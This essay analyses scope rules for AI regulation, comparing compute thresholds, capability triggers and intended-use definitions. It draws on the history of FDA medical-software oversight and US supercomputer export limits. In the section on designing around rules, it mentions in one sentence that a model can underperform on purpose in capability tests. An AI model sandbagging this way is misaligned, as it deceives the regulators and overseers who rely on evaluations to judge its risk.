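# Functional and threshold definitions for deciding which AI systems regulation covers

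## How a rule decides which technology it covers

The scope rule of a law on artificial intelligence (AI) determines which systems the law covers. Lawmakers can base the rule on a system's purpose, the harm it could do, a numerical technical threshold, its capabilities in tests, or the company that makes it. A poorly designed rule burdens harmless products or misses dangerous ones, and often does both. Companies can also redesign a product to change whether the rule covers it.

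Medical regulators have had to decide since the 1970s which software counts as a medical device, and export-control officials have had to decide for almost as long which computers are too powerful to sell freely abroad. AI laws borrow from both traditions. The European Union and three American states now have statutes on the most capable general-purpose models, as Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, and each statute combines a measure of computing power with some other test.

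Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued that no available definition of AI is suitable for setting the scope of a law. If a law defines AI as a machine that can achieve goals in the world, it covers a chess program, which needs no regulation. Read literally, the same definition excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car fails at its goal. Drafters still use such definitions and copy them from one another. Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, traced almost every legal definition of AI to one of four earlier definitions, which drafters often reuse in full in laws with quite different aims.

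### Five kinds of scope rule

A functional definition covers a product based on what it does or is meant to do. For example, car-safety rules apply to a foam cushion sold for seating a child in a car, but not to the same cushion sold for a garden chair. The rules depend on the maker's intended use, which regulators judge from the maker's claims and the product's labels and design. Medical-device law works the same way.

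A risk class is a grade based on how much harm a product's failure could cause, and it determines how strictly the law treats the product. European fireworks law puts party poppers in the lowest category and large display shells in the highest, which only specialists may use. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) lists four risk classes in the EU's AI Act: prohibited practices, high risk, limited risk and minimal risk.

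A rule with a technical threshold uses a measured number to determine what it covers. An American energy law regulates the efficiency of "small electric motors", which the Department of Energy defined in 2010 as motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower is not small. A federal court upheld the department's range in 2011. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the case to show how much can depend on who has the authority to choose the number.

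A capability trigger covers a product based on what it does in a test. Safety rules for flammable liquids, for example, have a laboratory warm a sample and record the temperature at which its vapour catches fire, regardless of what the liquid contains or what its maker sells it for. The result is a number, as with a technical threshold, but it measures the dangerous behaviour itself, whereas horsepower is only a fact about the machine.

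An entity-based trigger depends on characteristics of the company. Bank regulation, for example, depends largely on the size and type of the bank, while drug regulation applies to each drug. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) attribute this difference to where the risk comes from. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, but a drug company can do little to make a pill riskier after shipping it. They think AI developers resemble banks, and their sample statute would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research.

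### Two errors, and why lawmakers accept them

A scope rule is over-inclusive if it covers products that pose little risk and under-inclusive if it leaves out products that pose a lot of risk. According to Schuett, over-inclusion violates the legal principle of proportionality, which requires that a law go no further than its aim requires, and under-inclusion makes the law ineffective. One rule can make both errors. For example, a law that covered every machine able to handle physical objects would regulate vending machines along with industrial robots, but would leave out software that wrongly denies people loans.

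Errors of this kind come mostly from proxies, which are easily measured things that stand in for what lawmakers care about, as age stands in for maturity in voting law. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not object to proxies as such, since the law uses them all the time. Proxies become more of a problem the further they are from the harm. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the amount of computation used to train a model as a basis for regulation, but they describe several steps between that computation and risk. More computation goes with lower loss (the model's error on a training objective such as predicting text), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so training computation is only a crude guide to risk.

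Lawmakers could try to measure risk directly, but when Heim and Koessler compared eleven metrics, they provisionally judged the ones closest to harm to be the hardest to measure. They rated formal risk estimates high for correlation with risk but low for ease of measurement. Training computation rated medium for correlation and high for ease of measurement, and capability tests fell between the two. The number of users rated well on both criteria for some risks, but nobody knows that number before a product is on the market.

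### Rules and standards

The choice between an exact number and a looser phrase is an example of the choice between rules and standards in legal theory. A 50 km/h speed limit is a rule because its content is settled before anyone drives, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard because a court works out what it required afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers must gather the information and settle the answer in advance, but a standard costs more to use, because people must work out what it requires before acting and judges must do so again afterwards. The cost of writing a rule arises once, while the cost of interpreting a standard recurs with every use, so rules are more economical where the same question comes up often. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law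 intends when they can find out at little cost what it requires.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complicated law. Lawmakers can write a rule with many exceptions or a standard that is a single sentence. Much of the over- and under-inclusion that people blame on rules comes from making them simple.

The EU's AI Act combines a standard with a rule. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high impact capabilities", which is a standard. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation has such capabilities, which is a rule. With the standard alone, developers would be unsure whether the duties applied to them, so some would comply unnecessarily and others would break the law by accident. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes this problem for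 any vague definition.

A numerical limit also has a drawback, because designers can make a product that falls just outside it. A motor of 3.1 horsepower, for example, is outside the Department of Energy's range. Restructuring means changing a product's design, parts, claims or maker to escape a scope rule while its use stays much the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect AI developers to have the same incentive to keep models just below a computing limit, especially while people still disagree about which computation counts.

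### FLOP and FLOP per second

The most common technical threshold in AI law is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training repeatedly passes data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on numbers stored in the format computers usually use for fractions. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, ten times 10^25.

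Chip speed, measured in FLOP per second, relates to training compute as a car's speed relates to the distance it has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip at full speed performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, which a developer could reach by running ten thousand chips for about a year or fifty thousand for about eleven weeks. Capping the speed of chips therefore doesn't limit a model's training compute, because a developer can use more chips or run them for longer.

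Even specialists mix up total operations and operations per second. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as covering models that need more than 10^26 operations "per second". The bill's threshold was a total. A rate of 10^26 operations per second would take about 320 billion A100 chips running at once.

### Four invented systems

Suppose lawmakers want to cover any product that could cause deaths, whether by failing or by working well for someone with bad intentions, and to leave everything else alone. Four imaginary products show how the scope rules differ:

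- A large AI company sells a general chatbot trained with 3×10^26 FLOP. In tests it gives real help to people planning cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids.
- A software firm with forty employees sells hospitals an alert that watches patient records for signs of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. A laptop could train it.
- A university spin-off offers a biology model trained on genetic sequences with 5×10^23 FLOP. It can propose changes that would make a virus more dangerous.
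- An accounting group has trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP, and sells it only as a tool that reads invoices.

This law should cover the chatbot, the alert and the biology model, but not the invoice reader. In the table, "covered" and "left out" mark correct results, "missed" marks under-inclusion, and "needlessly covered" marks over-inclusion.

| Scope rule | Chatbot | Sepsis alert | Biology model | Invoice reader |
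|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function: software meant for diagnosing or treating patients | missed | covered | missed | left out |
| Risk class: products whose failure could kill or injure | unclear | covered | missed | left out |
| Technical threshold: more than 10^26 FLOP | covered | missed | missed | needlessly covered |
| The same threshold, plus a limit of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences | covered | missed | covered | needlessly covered |
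| Capability: tests show real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon | covered | missed | covered | left out |
| Entity: the maker spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI | covered | missed | missed | left out |

None of the six classifies all four products correctly. The biology model falls outside the risk class because its failures only waste some of a laboratory's time, even though it is dangerous when it works. The chatbot has no settled grade because a wrong answer about a drug dose can do much more harm than a wrong answer about a recipe.

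The lower limit for biology models comes from a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. It corrects the result in the table but may not solve the problem in practice. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute limits suit specialised biology tools, because data quality matters more to these tools' capabilities and because they need roughly a hundred times less compute than general models. A limit low enough to catch the dangerous tools could also cover a great many laboratories.

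The invoice reader is harder to judge than its row of results suggests. Testers who use the product as sold will find that it reads invoices. If they test the underlying model without the accounting group's restrictions, they may find that it can do much of what the chatbot can. The executive order's broad definition took the stricter view and covered a model even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. Lawmakers who worry that someone could steal the model would see a reason to cover it.

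The entity trigger misses both small makers, partly by design. Ball and Ramakrishnan aim only at the risks of the most advanced systems, want to spare small firms, and leave narrow tools such as the sepsis alert to other laws. Separate laws can complement each other here, since a functional definition and a capability trigger together sort all four products correctly. Schuett also recommends combining elements within one rule, for example by covering facial recognition only where the police use it and developers built it with a particular training method. Joining conditions with "and" reduces over-inclusion, while joining them with "or" reduces under-inclusion but usually covers more harmless products.

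### Four questions to ask of a scope rule

One test of a rule is whether developers can know in advance that it covers their product. Training compute meets this test well because developers plan expensive training runs carefully and can estimate the total compute before they begin. A company can also find its spending in its own accounts. Capability becomes apparent only during or after training, and Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of it highly unreliable, so a rule triggered by capability cannot easily govern how a developer trains the model.

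It also matters whether an outsider can check if a system is covered. Heim and Koessler rate training compute highly here too, since the companies that rent out computing power could confirm the total without seeing the model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that all of them rely on figures from developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. Risk classes have a similar weakness. The legal scholar Ebers, cited in *Bounding the Black Box*, objects that providers under the EU's AI Act largely certify their own compliance.

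As technology improves, a fixed computing limit can cover too many firms and miss capable models at the same time. The amount of computation that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years, which brings more and smaller firms over the limit. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute and stay under it. Lawmakers can avoid a fixed number by covering whichever models are the most advanced at the time. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that a model then drops out of the category when a better one appears, even though its own risks haven't changed. Definitions based on use have lasted better in at least one case. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revised its definition of an AI system. Cavello and colleagues observe that the Algorithmic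 Accountability Act, an American bill that defines its subject by the decisions a system affects, needed no such change.

Finally, rules differ in how easily a maker can design around them. A training-compute limit now looks easier to avoid than Heim and Koessler thought in 2024, when they argued that a developer who cuts the compute also cuts the capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model below the limit, including training a smaller model further and using more compute when the model answers. Capability triggers can also be avoided, since a developer can choose easy tests, or a model can underperform on purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous abilities trigger the law, developers have a reason not to look for them. A functional definition can be the easiest to escape, because if regulators judge intended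 use by the label alone, the maker can change the label without changing the code.

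## Medical software regulated by its intended use, 1976 to 2016

In the United States, whether a computer program is a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The original Act required devices to be safe but left the government to prove that a product was not (FDA, 1996). The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 set up the present system of three risk classes. Makers of Class I devices must register with FDA and follow general rules, such as those on labelling and manufacturing quality. Makers of Class II devices must also follow rules for their particular type of device and usually submit a premarket notification showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices need FDA's approval before sale.

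FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* gives the current definition of a device: an instrument, machine, "contrivance" or similar article that is recognised in an official reference work on medicines, or that its maker intends either for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease or for affecting the structure or a function of the body. The definition excludes articles that work mainly by chemical action or by being metabolised, which separates devices from drugs. The list of articles doesn't mention software. Harvey Rudolph, an official in FDA's device centre, told the 1996 workshop that much software counted as a component or accessory of another device, and that the rest was probably a "contrivance".

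The regulation on intended use, quoted in FDA's *Mobile Medical Applications* (2015), concerns a company's "objective intent", meaning what an outsider can infer from its labels, advertising, spoken or written statements, and the way it distributes the product. FDA gives the example of an app that switches on a phone's light, which is not a medical device if its maker offers it for general lighting. The same code becomes a device if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients, because its intended use then resembles that of an ophthalmoscope, the instrument doctors use to look into the eye.

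### The draft policies of 1987 and 1989

This definition covers far more software than FDA could review. Every device must meet all the Act's requirements unless a regulation exempts it, and Rudolph said that applying them rigorously to all medical software would put "a tremendous burden" on both the agency and the medical community. In September 1987 FDA therefore published a draft policy exempting some products from registration and premarket notification. Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, list the four exempt kinds: general-purpose articles, programs that licensed practitioners made for their own practice, programs for teaching and non-clinical research, and programs that left room for "competent human intervention".

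A second draft in 1989 kept this approach and added material on blood-bank software. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996) reproduces the draft's test, under which FDA would not actively oversee software if its makers meant it to involve "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs", such as a clinician using judgement and experience to check the output. The clinician was the safeguard, so the software needed less scrutiny. This could exempt a program that suggested a diagnosis to a doctor, but not one that passed its result straight to a treatment machine. The exemption never applied to components or accessories of devices that FDA had already classified. These took the class of the parent device.

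By 1996 FDA had found two problems with the test. Some companies were selling accessories to classified devices without any submission, probably because they had misunderstood which products the draft covered. The deeper problem was that as software grew more complex, FDA found it harder to decide when practitioners understood a program well enough to notice a significant error. A clinician who can't follow how a program reached its answer can still overrule it, but has little basis for doing so.

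In practice, FDA's reviewers were already relying less on the clinician. At the January 1996 workshop, Mark Massi, who reviewed heart devices, discussed programs that interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. He said reviewers worried less about the algorithm if it used familiar measurements and a suitable physician reread the result. But because clinicians of all kinds used these programs, FDA routinely requested performance statistics for each interpretation a program could give.

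Another way to keep a person in the process was to narrow the intended use. In 1995 FDA approved the first two computer-assisted readers of Pap smears, the cell samples that laboratories check for signs of cervical cancer, but only for rereading slides that a person had already judged normal. In principle, a slide that the machine wrongly passed left the patient no worse off, since a person had passed it too.

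Rudolph told the same workshop that FDA had no software policy, only a draft. He planned to replace the draft with formal exemptions based on risk, and he listed possible criteria, including the seriousness of the disease, the time available for using the information and the clarity of the algorithm. FDA held a further workshop in September 1996 but never issued the general policy. It withdrew the 1989 draft in January 2005, after an unfinished policy had guided it for more than seventeen years, counting from the 1987 version. FDA (2005) had to publish a correction because it had listed the draft as both current and withdrawn. The agency later explained that medical software had grown so much in number and variety that the draft no longer dealt with all the issues. According to Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps*, regulators had decided that a single policy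 for all such software would be impractical.

### Mobile apps in three groups

After 2005 FDA dealt with software one type at a time. The smartphone then brought a large number of new health products, many from companies that had never dealt with a medical regulator. FDA issued guidance on mobile apps in September 2013 and a revised version in February 2015. Arnold & Porter (2015), a law firm, found no substantive change between them, since most of the updates were to the lists of examples. The guidance sorts apps into three groups:

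- **Regulated apps** are devices that could put a patient at risk if they didn't work properly. They include apps that control an insulin pump, turn a phone with electrodes into an ECG recorder, or calculate a radiation dose for a particular patient.
- **Apps that FDA leaves alone** may meet the definition of a device but pose little risk. They include reminders to take medicine, calculators for body mass index, tools for looking up drug interactions, and checklists that turn a user's symptoms into a list of possible conditions.
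- **Apps that are not devices** include medical dictionaries, flash cards for students, billing software and hospital room schedulers.

FDA applies enforcement discretion to the middle group, a regulator's announced choice not to enforce a rule against some products the rule covers. The law stays the same, and the guidance binds neither FDA nor the public. Enforcement discretion let FDA correct for a very broad definition without asking Congress to rewrite it, but the makers of these apps could rely only on the agency's stated intention.

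A maker's claims could move a product between the groups. An app that tracks exercise for general fitness is not a device, but the same app falls into the middle group if its maker markets it for treating a disease. Software that displays X-ray images for diagnosis is a Class II device. FDA said it would leave alone an app that showed such images only for purposes like meetings or consultations with patients, if the screen carried a permanent notice such as "for informational purposes only and not intended for diagnostic use".

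FDA did not hold phone makers responsible for the medical apps people ran on their phones, or app stores responsible for the medical apps people bought there. A phone maker that did not market its phone for medical use was not a device manufacturer, even if the phone could run a regulated app. The rules for manufacturers also did not apply to a doctor who built an ECG recorder for patients and shared it within a group practice, but they would apply if the doctor promoted the recorder to other doctors.

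Programs that only transfer, store or display data from medical devices were in Class III, the strictest class, until FDA moved them to Class I in February 2011. FDA (2015) then concluded from experience that they posed a low risk and stopped enforcing device requirements for them. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software functions, including these, from the definition of a device. The mobile guidance expressly left open the hardest question, how to treat software that analyses a particular patient's data to support a clinician's decision.

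### The international risk matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, proposed a common way to grade such software in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The framework applies to software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device, so it excludes the code that runs a pacemaker. It grades each product by the patient's condition and by how much the software's output matters to the decision about care.

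A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious decline. It is serious if accuracy matters for avoiding unnecessary procedures or irreversible harm but treatment is not normally urgent. It is non-serious if the illness develops slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment. The software's output has the most weight when it treats or diagnoses, because someone will act on it immediately or soon. It has less weight when it "drives" care by guiding the next test or treatment, and the least when it only "informs" care, meaning that it will not trigger action in the near term. Combining the seriousness of the condition with the weight of the output gives four categories, from I (low impact) to IV (very high impact).

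| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | **IV**: tells a bleed from a clot in a stroke patient | **III**: plans radiation treatment for a tumour | **II**: scores a person's risk of stroke or heart disease |
| Serious | **III**: detects interrupted breathing in a sleeper and sounds a tone | **II**: helps a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat | **I**: stores old blood-pressure readings for later review |
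| Non-serious | **II**: diagnoses astigmatism, a common fault in the eye's focus | **I**: guides the choice of the next test for astigmatism | **I**: lists treatments for astigmatism |

The forum supplied all the examples except those for diagnosing astigmatism and listing its treatments, which follow from the forum's definitions. Each step down the table or to the right lowers the category by one until it reaches I, so a condition one level less severe offsets an output one level more decisive. If untrained people use the software for a serious condition without professional support, the forum treats the condition as critical, which raises the category by one in every column. A product for several conditions takes the highest category that applies.

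An imaginary program analyses a photograph of a mole and scores the chance that it is melanoma, a skin cancer that can kill and may need urgent treatment, so the condition is critical. If the maker states that the program determines whether a mole is cancerous, it diagnoses, and the matrix puts it in category IV. If the maker states that the score supplements a dermatologist's own examination, the program drives care and falls into category III. If the maker describes the score as a record for the dermatologist to look over at a later check-up, the program informs care and falls into category II. The code is the same in all three cases, so the program misses the same cancers. IMDRF's own examples follow this pattern. Software that identifies a skin lesion as malignant or benign is in category IV, and software that supplements the other information a clinician uses to make that diagnosis is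 in category III.

Software's category can depend on the verb its maker uses to describe it. The forum counted software that will "detect" a disease as diagnosing, but software that will "identify early signs" of one as driving care. The hospital sepsis alert, one of the four invented systems used earlier to compare scope rules, would be in category IV if its maker advertised it as detecting sepsis and in category III if the maker advertised it as spotting early signs, even though it would bring a nurse to the bedside in both cases.

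Even the forum had trouble applying its own definitions. One of its category I examples is software that reads wearable sensors on elderly patients with several chronic illnesses and alerts caregivers to signs of a respiratory infection. Identifying early signs of a disease counts as driving care, and a patient group that is fragile with respect to the disease points to a critical condition. On that reading, the product would belong in category III. IMDRF described the matrix as a shared vocabulary, not a regulatory classification. IMDRF (2025) has since added guidance on hazards that come from a product's design as well as its intended use.

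### Durability and the maker's word

A scope rule based on intended use has no technical threshold, so faster computers do not make it obsolete. An app that checks for irregular heart rhythms meets the definition of a device for the same reason a desktop program with that function does, and FDA applied the same approach to both.

The drawback of this flexibility is continual interpretation, as Kaplow's account of standards would predict. FDA had to write long lists of examples, and it still encouraged makers of apps that analyse an individual patient's data to contact the agency about which requirements applied. The 1989 exemption, however, became outdated because it relied on an assumption about the technology, that a clinician could understand a program well enough to catch its mistakes.

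IMDRF's matrix rests on a similar assumption. Its lower categories are reasonable if clinicians weigh the output against other evidence, since they may then catch a missed melanoma. But the forum warned that users can become over-reliant on software and stop questioning it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* makes the same point about European law, including Rule 11, which grades medical software by the decisions it informs. The stated purpose determines whether an AI system counts as informing or driving a decision, even though its actual influence depends on how people behave when they use it.

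The maker has the most control over how intended use is determined where regulators look only at its own documents. Under IMDRF's definition, intended use is what the maker's specifications, instructions and other information reflect, and the software's category relies on an "accurate and complete" statement from the maker. The American regulation allows regulators to consider other evidence. In the version that FDA quoted in 2015, a company's intent could also be shown by people using its product, with its knowledge, for a purpose it neither labelled nor advertised.

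A company that disclaims diagnosis can't advertise diagnosis, and hospitals and insurers have less reason to buy its product. This discourages companies from disclaiming medical uses, but less so when customers can see the medical use for themselves. Thorogood, Touré and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic database software as medical devices*, report that developers of tools for exploring genetic data tend to deny that the tools interpret anything, and describe them as a "bridge" to the scientific literature.

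Thorogood and colleagues also describe a dispute over how far FDA may look beyond such descriptions. The agency tried to amend the regulation to let it judge intent from the "totality of evidence". Companies objected that they could no longer tell whether merely knowing about an unapproved use would count against them, and FDA suspended the change. The wording later returned, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires new labelling where "the totality of the evidence" establishes that a manufacturer objectively intends an unapproved use.

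## Computers and encryption controlled by numerical limits, 1979 to 2006

Medical regulators can start from a product's intended purpose, but that purpose is of little use to export officials. A fast computer sold for weather forecasting can also simulate a nuclear explosion, and its maker does not control how a foreign buyer uses it. Officials call goods with both civilian and military applications "dual-use".

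The United States has restricted dual-use exports since the 1940s. The Export Administration Act of 1979 gave the Commerce Department power to require a licence for sensitive exports. The department keeps a control list that describes each item in technical terms, often with a numerical limit. An exporter checks whether the product exceeds the limit, and then whether selling it to that destination and buyer requires a licence. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their lists through a committee called CoCom, which could block a member's sale to the Soviet bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, lets each member make its own licensing decisions.

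The 1979 Act also recognised that an export control can be pointless. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, summarised the Act's idea of "foreign availability" as meaning that controlled countries can already get comparable goods elsewhere, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. FDA can regulate thermometers however many factories make them, but an export limit works only on goods that a government can still keep from a buyer.

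### From a list of machines to a number

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries. Personal computers made that impossible, because manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them through many dealers. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of them, including IBM's PC-XT. After that, officials needed a way to separate ordinary computers from the ones worth controlling.

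*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes how officials set a numerical limit for supercomputers. Japan was the only serious competitor to American supercomputer makers, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their exports. At first they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines, and American officials informally added any new computer that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. Manufacturers complained that they could not see the terms and that licensing decisions looked arbitrary. In December 1988 the Commerce Department published a proposed definition of a supercomputer, with a threshold of 160 million operations per second, the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s machine.

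In June 1990, CoCom adopted a common measure of computer performance called composite theoretical performance (CTP). It estimates how many operations a computer could perform each second at most, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The calculation takes the speed of each processor, gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers (a 32-bit operation counts for two-thirds of a 64-bit one), and combines the processors with some allowance for the efficiency they lose by working together. Total processing performance, which the United States has used since 2022 to limit exports of AI chips, also combines speed with the length of the numbers.

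CTP depends only on hardware, so an exporter could calculate a machine's rating from its specifications before offering it for sale, and an official could repeat the calculation. CoCom's members did not want a test that involved running programs, because the result would partly reflect the quality of the software. In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed to require security safeguards for computers rated at 195 MTOPS or more, and they stopped listing machines by name.

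### A limit that rose a thousandfold

The limit soon covered workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used. People did not think of these machines as supercomputers, but the rules now treated their makers as supercomputer companies. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked for higher limits because the company's workstations had exceeded the existing ones.

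In 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers instead of using one limit for all of them. Exports to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 3 had about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and most of the argument over the following years was about its limit. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Libya, could buy practically nothing. The table draws on Goodman and colleagues, GAO's reports, and McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006).

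| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | What the limit governed |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers, as agreed with Japan |
| December 1993 | 1,500 | Supercomputers, as agreed with Japan |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
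| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |

Between 1991 and 2002 the limit rose by a factor of about 970, doubling roughly every thirteen months on average. But the Tier 3 limit did not change from the beginning of 1996 until the summer of 1999, and then rose about 27-fold in two and a half years.

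For a few years, the limit depended on the type of buyer. A military laboratory in Tier 3 needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS, while a civilian company could buy a machine more than three times as fast without one. Applying this rule required knowing who the buyer was. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Russia evaded the licence requirements to obtain sixteen IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. Russia agreed to move them to a civilian computing centre only after two years of negotiation. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Federal Register, 2000) ended the distinction between civilian and military buyers and set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS for both. The stated reason was that computers up to that speed were so widely sold that a lower limit would be neither realistic nor enforceable.

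### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman and colleagues, whose study the Commerce Department funded, considered how a government should choose such a number. They began from three premises: some problems important to national security require very fast computers, some countries of concern can work on those problems, and the computers have features that make them possible to control. If either of the first two is false, there is no reason for the policy, and if the third is false, the policy cannot work.

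The researchers turned the premises into a test with two measurements. The floor is the performance of the best computer that a government can no longer keep from a determined buyer. This is either the fastest Western machine that has become uncontrollable or the fastest machine that the countries of concern have or can build, whichever is faster. To find the ceiling, the researchers asked practitioners for the least powerful computer adequate for each feared application and looked up its CTP. The ceiling is the lowest of these requirements that is still above the floor. Any limit between the floor and the ceiling can be enforced and still keep buyers from computers that a feared application needs. No such limit exists if all the important applications can run on computers at or below the floor.

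To find the floor, Goodman and colleagues had to judge what makes a computer hard to control. They considered its size, its price, how many units were in use, whether dealers or the maker sold it, and how easily an owner could upgrade it. A refrigerator-sized machine that only the maker's engineers can install is easier to trace than a workstation sold by the thousand through dealers. They assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its release, once a second-hand market had formed, though they conceded that one year might be more accurate for some models.

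By this reckoning the floor in mid-1995 was between 4,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research applications started at around 7,000, and a group of battlefield uses, such as detailed weather forecasts and defence against anti-ship missiles, at around 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore passed the test. But Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, which would make the first group impossible to control, and to exceed 16,000 before 2000, which would do the same to the second. The computing needed for a given problem also tends to fall as algorithms improve. Only new and more demanding military uses could keep the ceiling above the floor, so Goodman and colleagues recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year.

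*Building on the Basics* was much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995, and the new civilian limit of 7,000 was at the top of the study's recommended range. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers was below the study's floor, so it covered machines that the study considered impossible to withhold. The government did not change either limit for more than three years. If the study's forecast was right, the floor passed the civilian limit in 1997, and for about two years the United States required licences for computers it could not control.

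A second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), found hardware controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". There were many military applications, but it was getting harder to find any that strongly met all three premises.

Market data gave a fair idea of the floor, but the ceiling was harder to measure because it depended on knowing which countries could use a given computer for which weapon. American security agencies had given few answers when asked for this information for the 1998 study. Later limits therefore followed the market. In August 2000 the government expected computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, and it set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The law required the President to report on every significant military use of computers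 up to the new level. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the 1998 study had listed 172 such uses, and the President's report covered 22. Forty-seven of the 172 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the change released. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS again focused on the availability of computers.

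### Joining machines below the limit

The limit applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could assemble a faster system from machines that needed no licence. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor had a rating between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Suppose a weapons laboratory in a Tier 3 country bought forty computers with one 3,500 MTOPS processor each. Each computer would be at an eighth of the 28,000 MTOPS limit, but their ratings would add up to 140,000. Even if the machines lost half of that waiting for each other's results, the laboratory would have the equivalent of 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit.

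The figure of 70,000 is realistic. GAO reported that a Commerce Department advisory committee had found clusters with that performance built from readily available parts, and that Lawrence Livermore, a U.S. nuclear weapons laboratory, had confirmed the finding. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, and the necessary software was widely available. One Indian facility on the Commerce Department's list of suspect buyers was advertising a system made from clustered workstations. GAO concluded that the export control system for high-performance computers was "ineffective".

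Goodman and colleagues had known about clusters in 1995 but left them out of the floor, for a reason that was still partly valid. Clusters work well on jobs that split into pieces computers can finish independently, such as trying many passwords, but badly when every piece constantly needs results from the others, as in some weather models. Those jobs suffered because the connections between ordinary computers were ten to a hundred times worse than those inside an integrated supercomputer. GAO therefore warned against multiplying one machine's MTOPS by the number of machines. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, added that a cluster is harder to run than to build, since staff must schedule jobs and move data by hand. So the 70,000 MTOPS clusters could not match a 70,000 MTOPS supercomputer on every task, but they were good enough on many tasks to make a 28,000 MTOPS limit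 look arbitrary.

A buyer could also upgrade a legal machine after delivery. Many workstations of the mid-1990s had empty slots, so their owner could add processors by switching off the power and inserting a board. *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, part of a congressional committee's work on technology transfers to China, cites a Defense Department warning that a foreign buyer could report the purchase of a system just under 7,000 MTOPS and later add processors rated below 2,000 MTOPS each without having to report them.

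Export controls also encouraged other countries to learn to build supercomputers by combining commercial processors. India obtained an American Cray supercomputer for its weather service in 1986, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers responded by building their own machines this way, and in 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which combined 64 processors to reach a peak of 1.5 billion operations per second.

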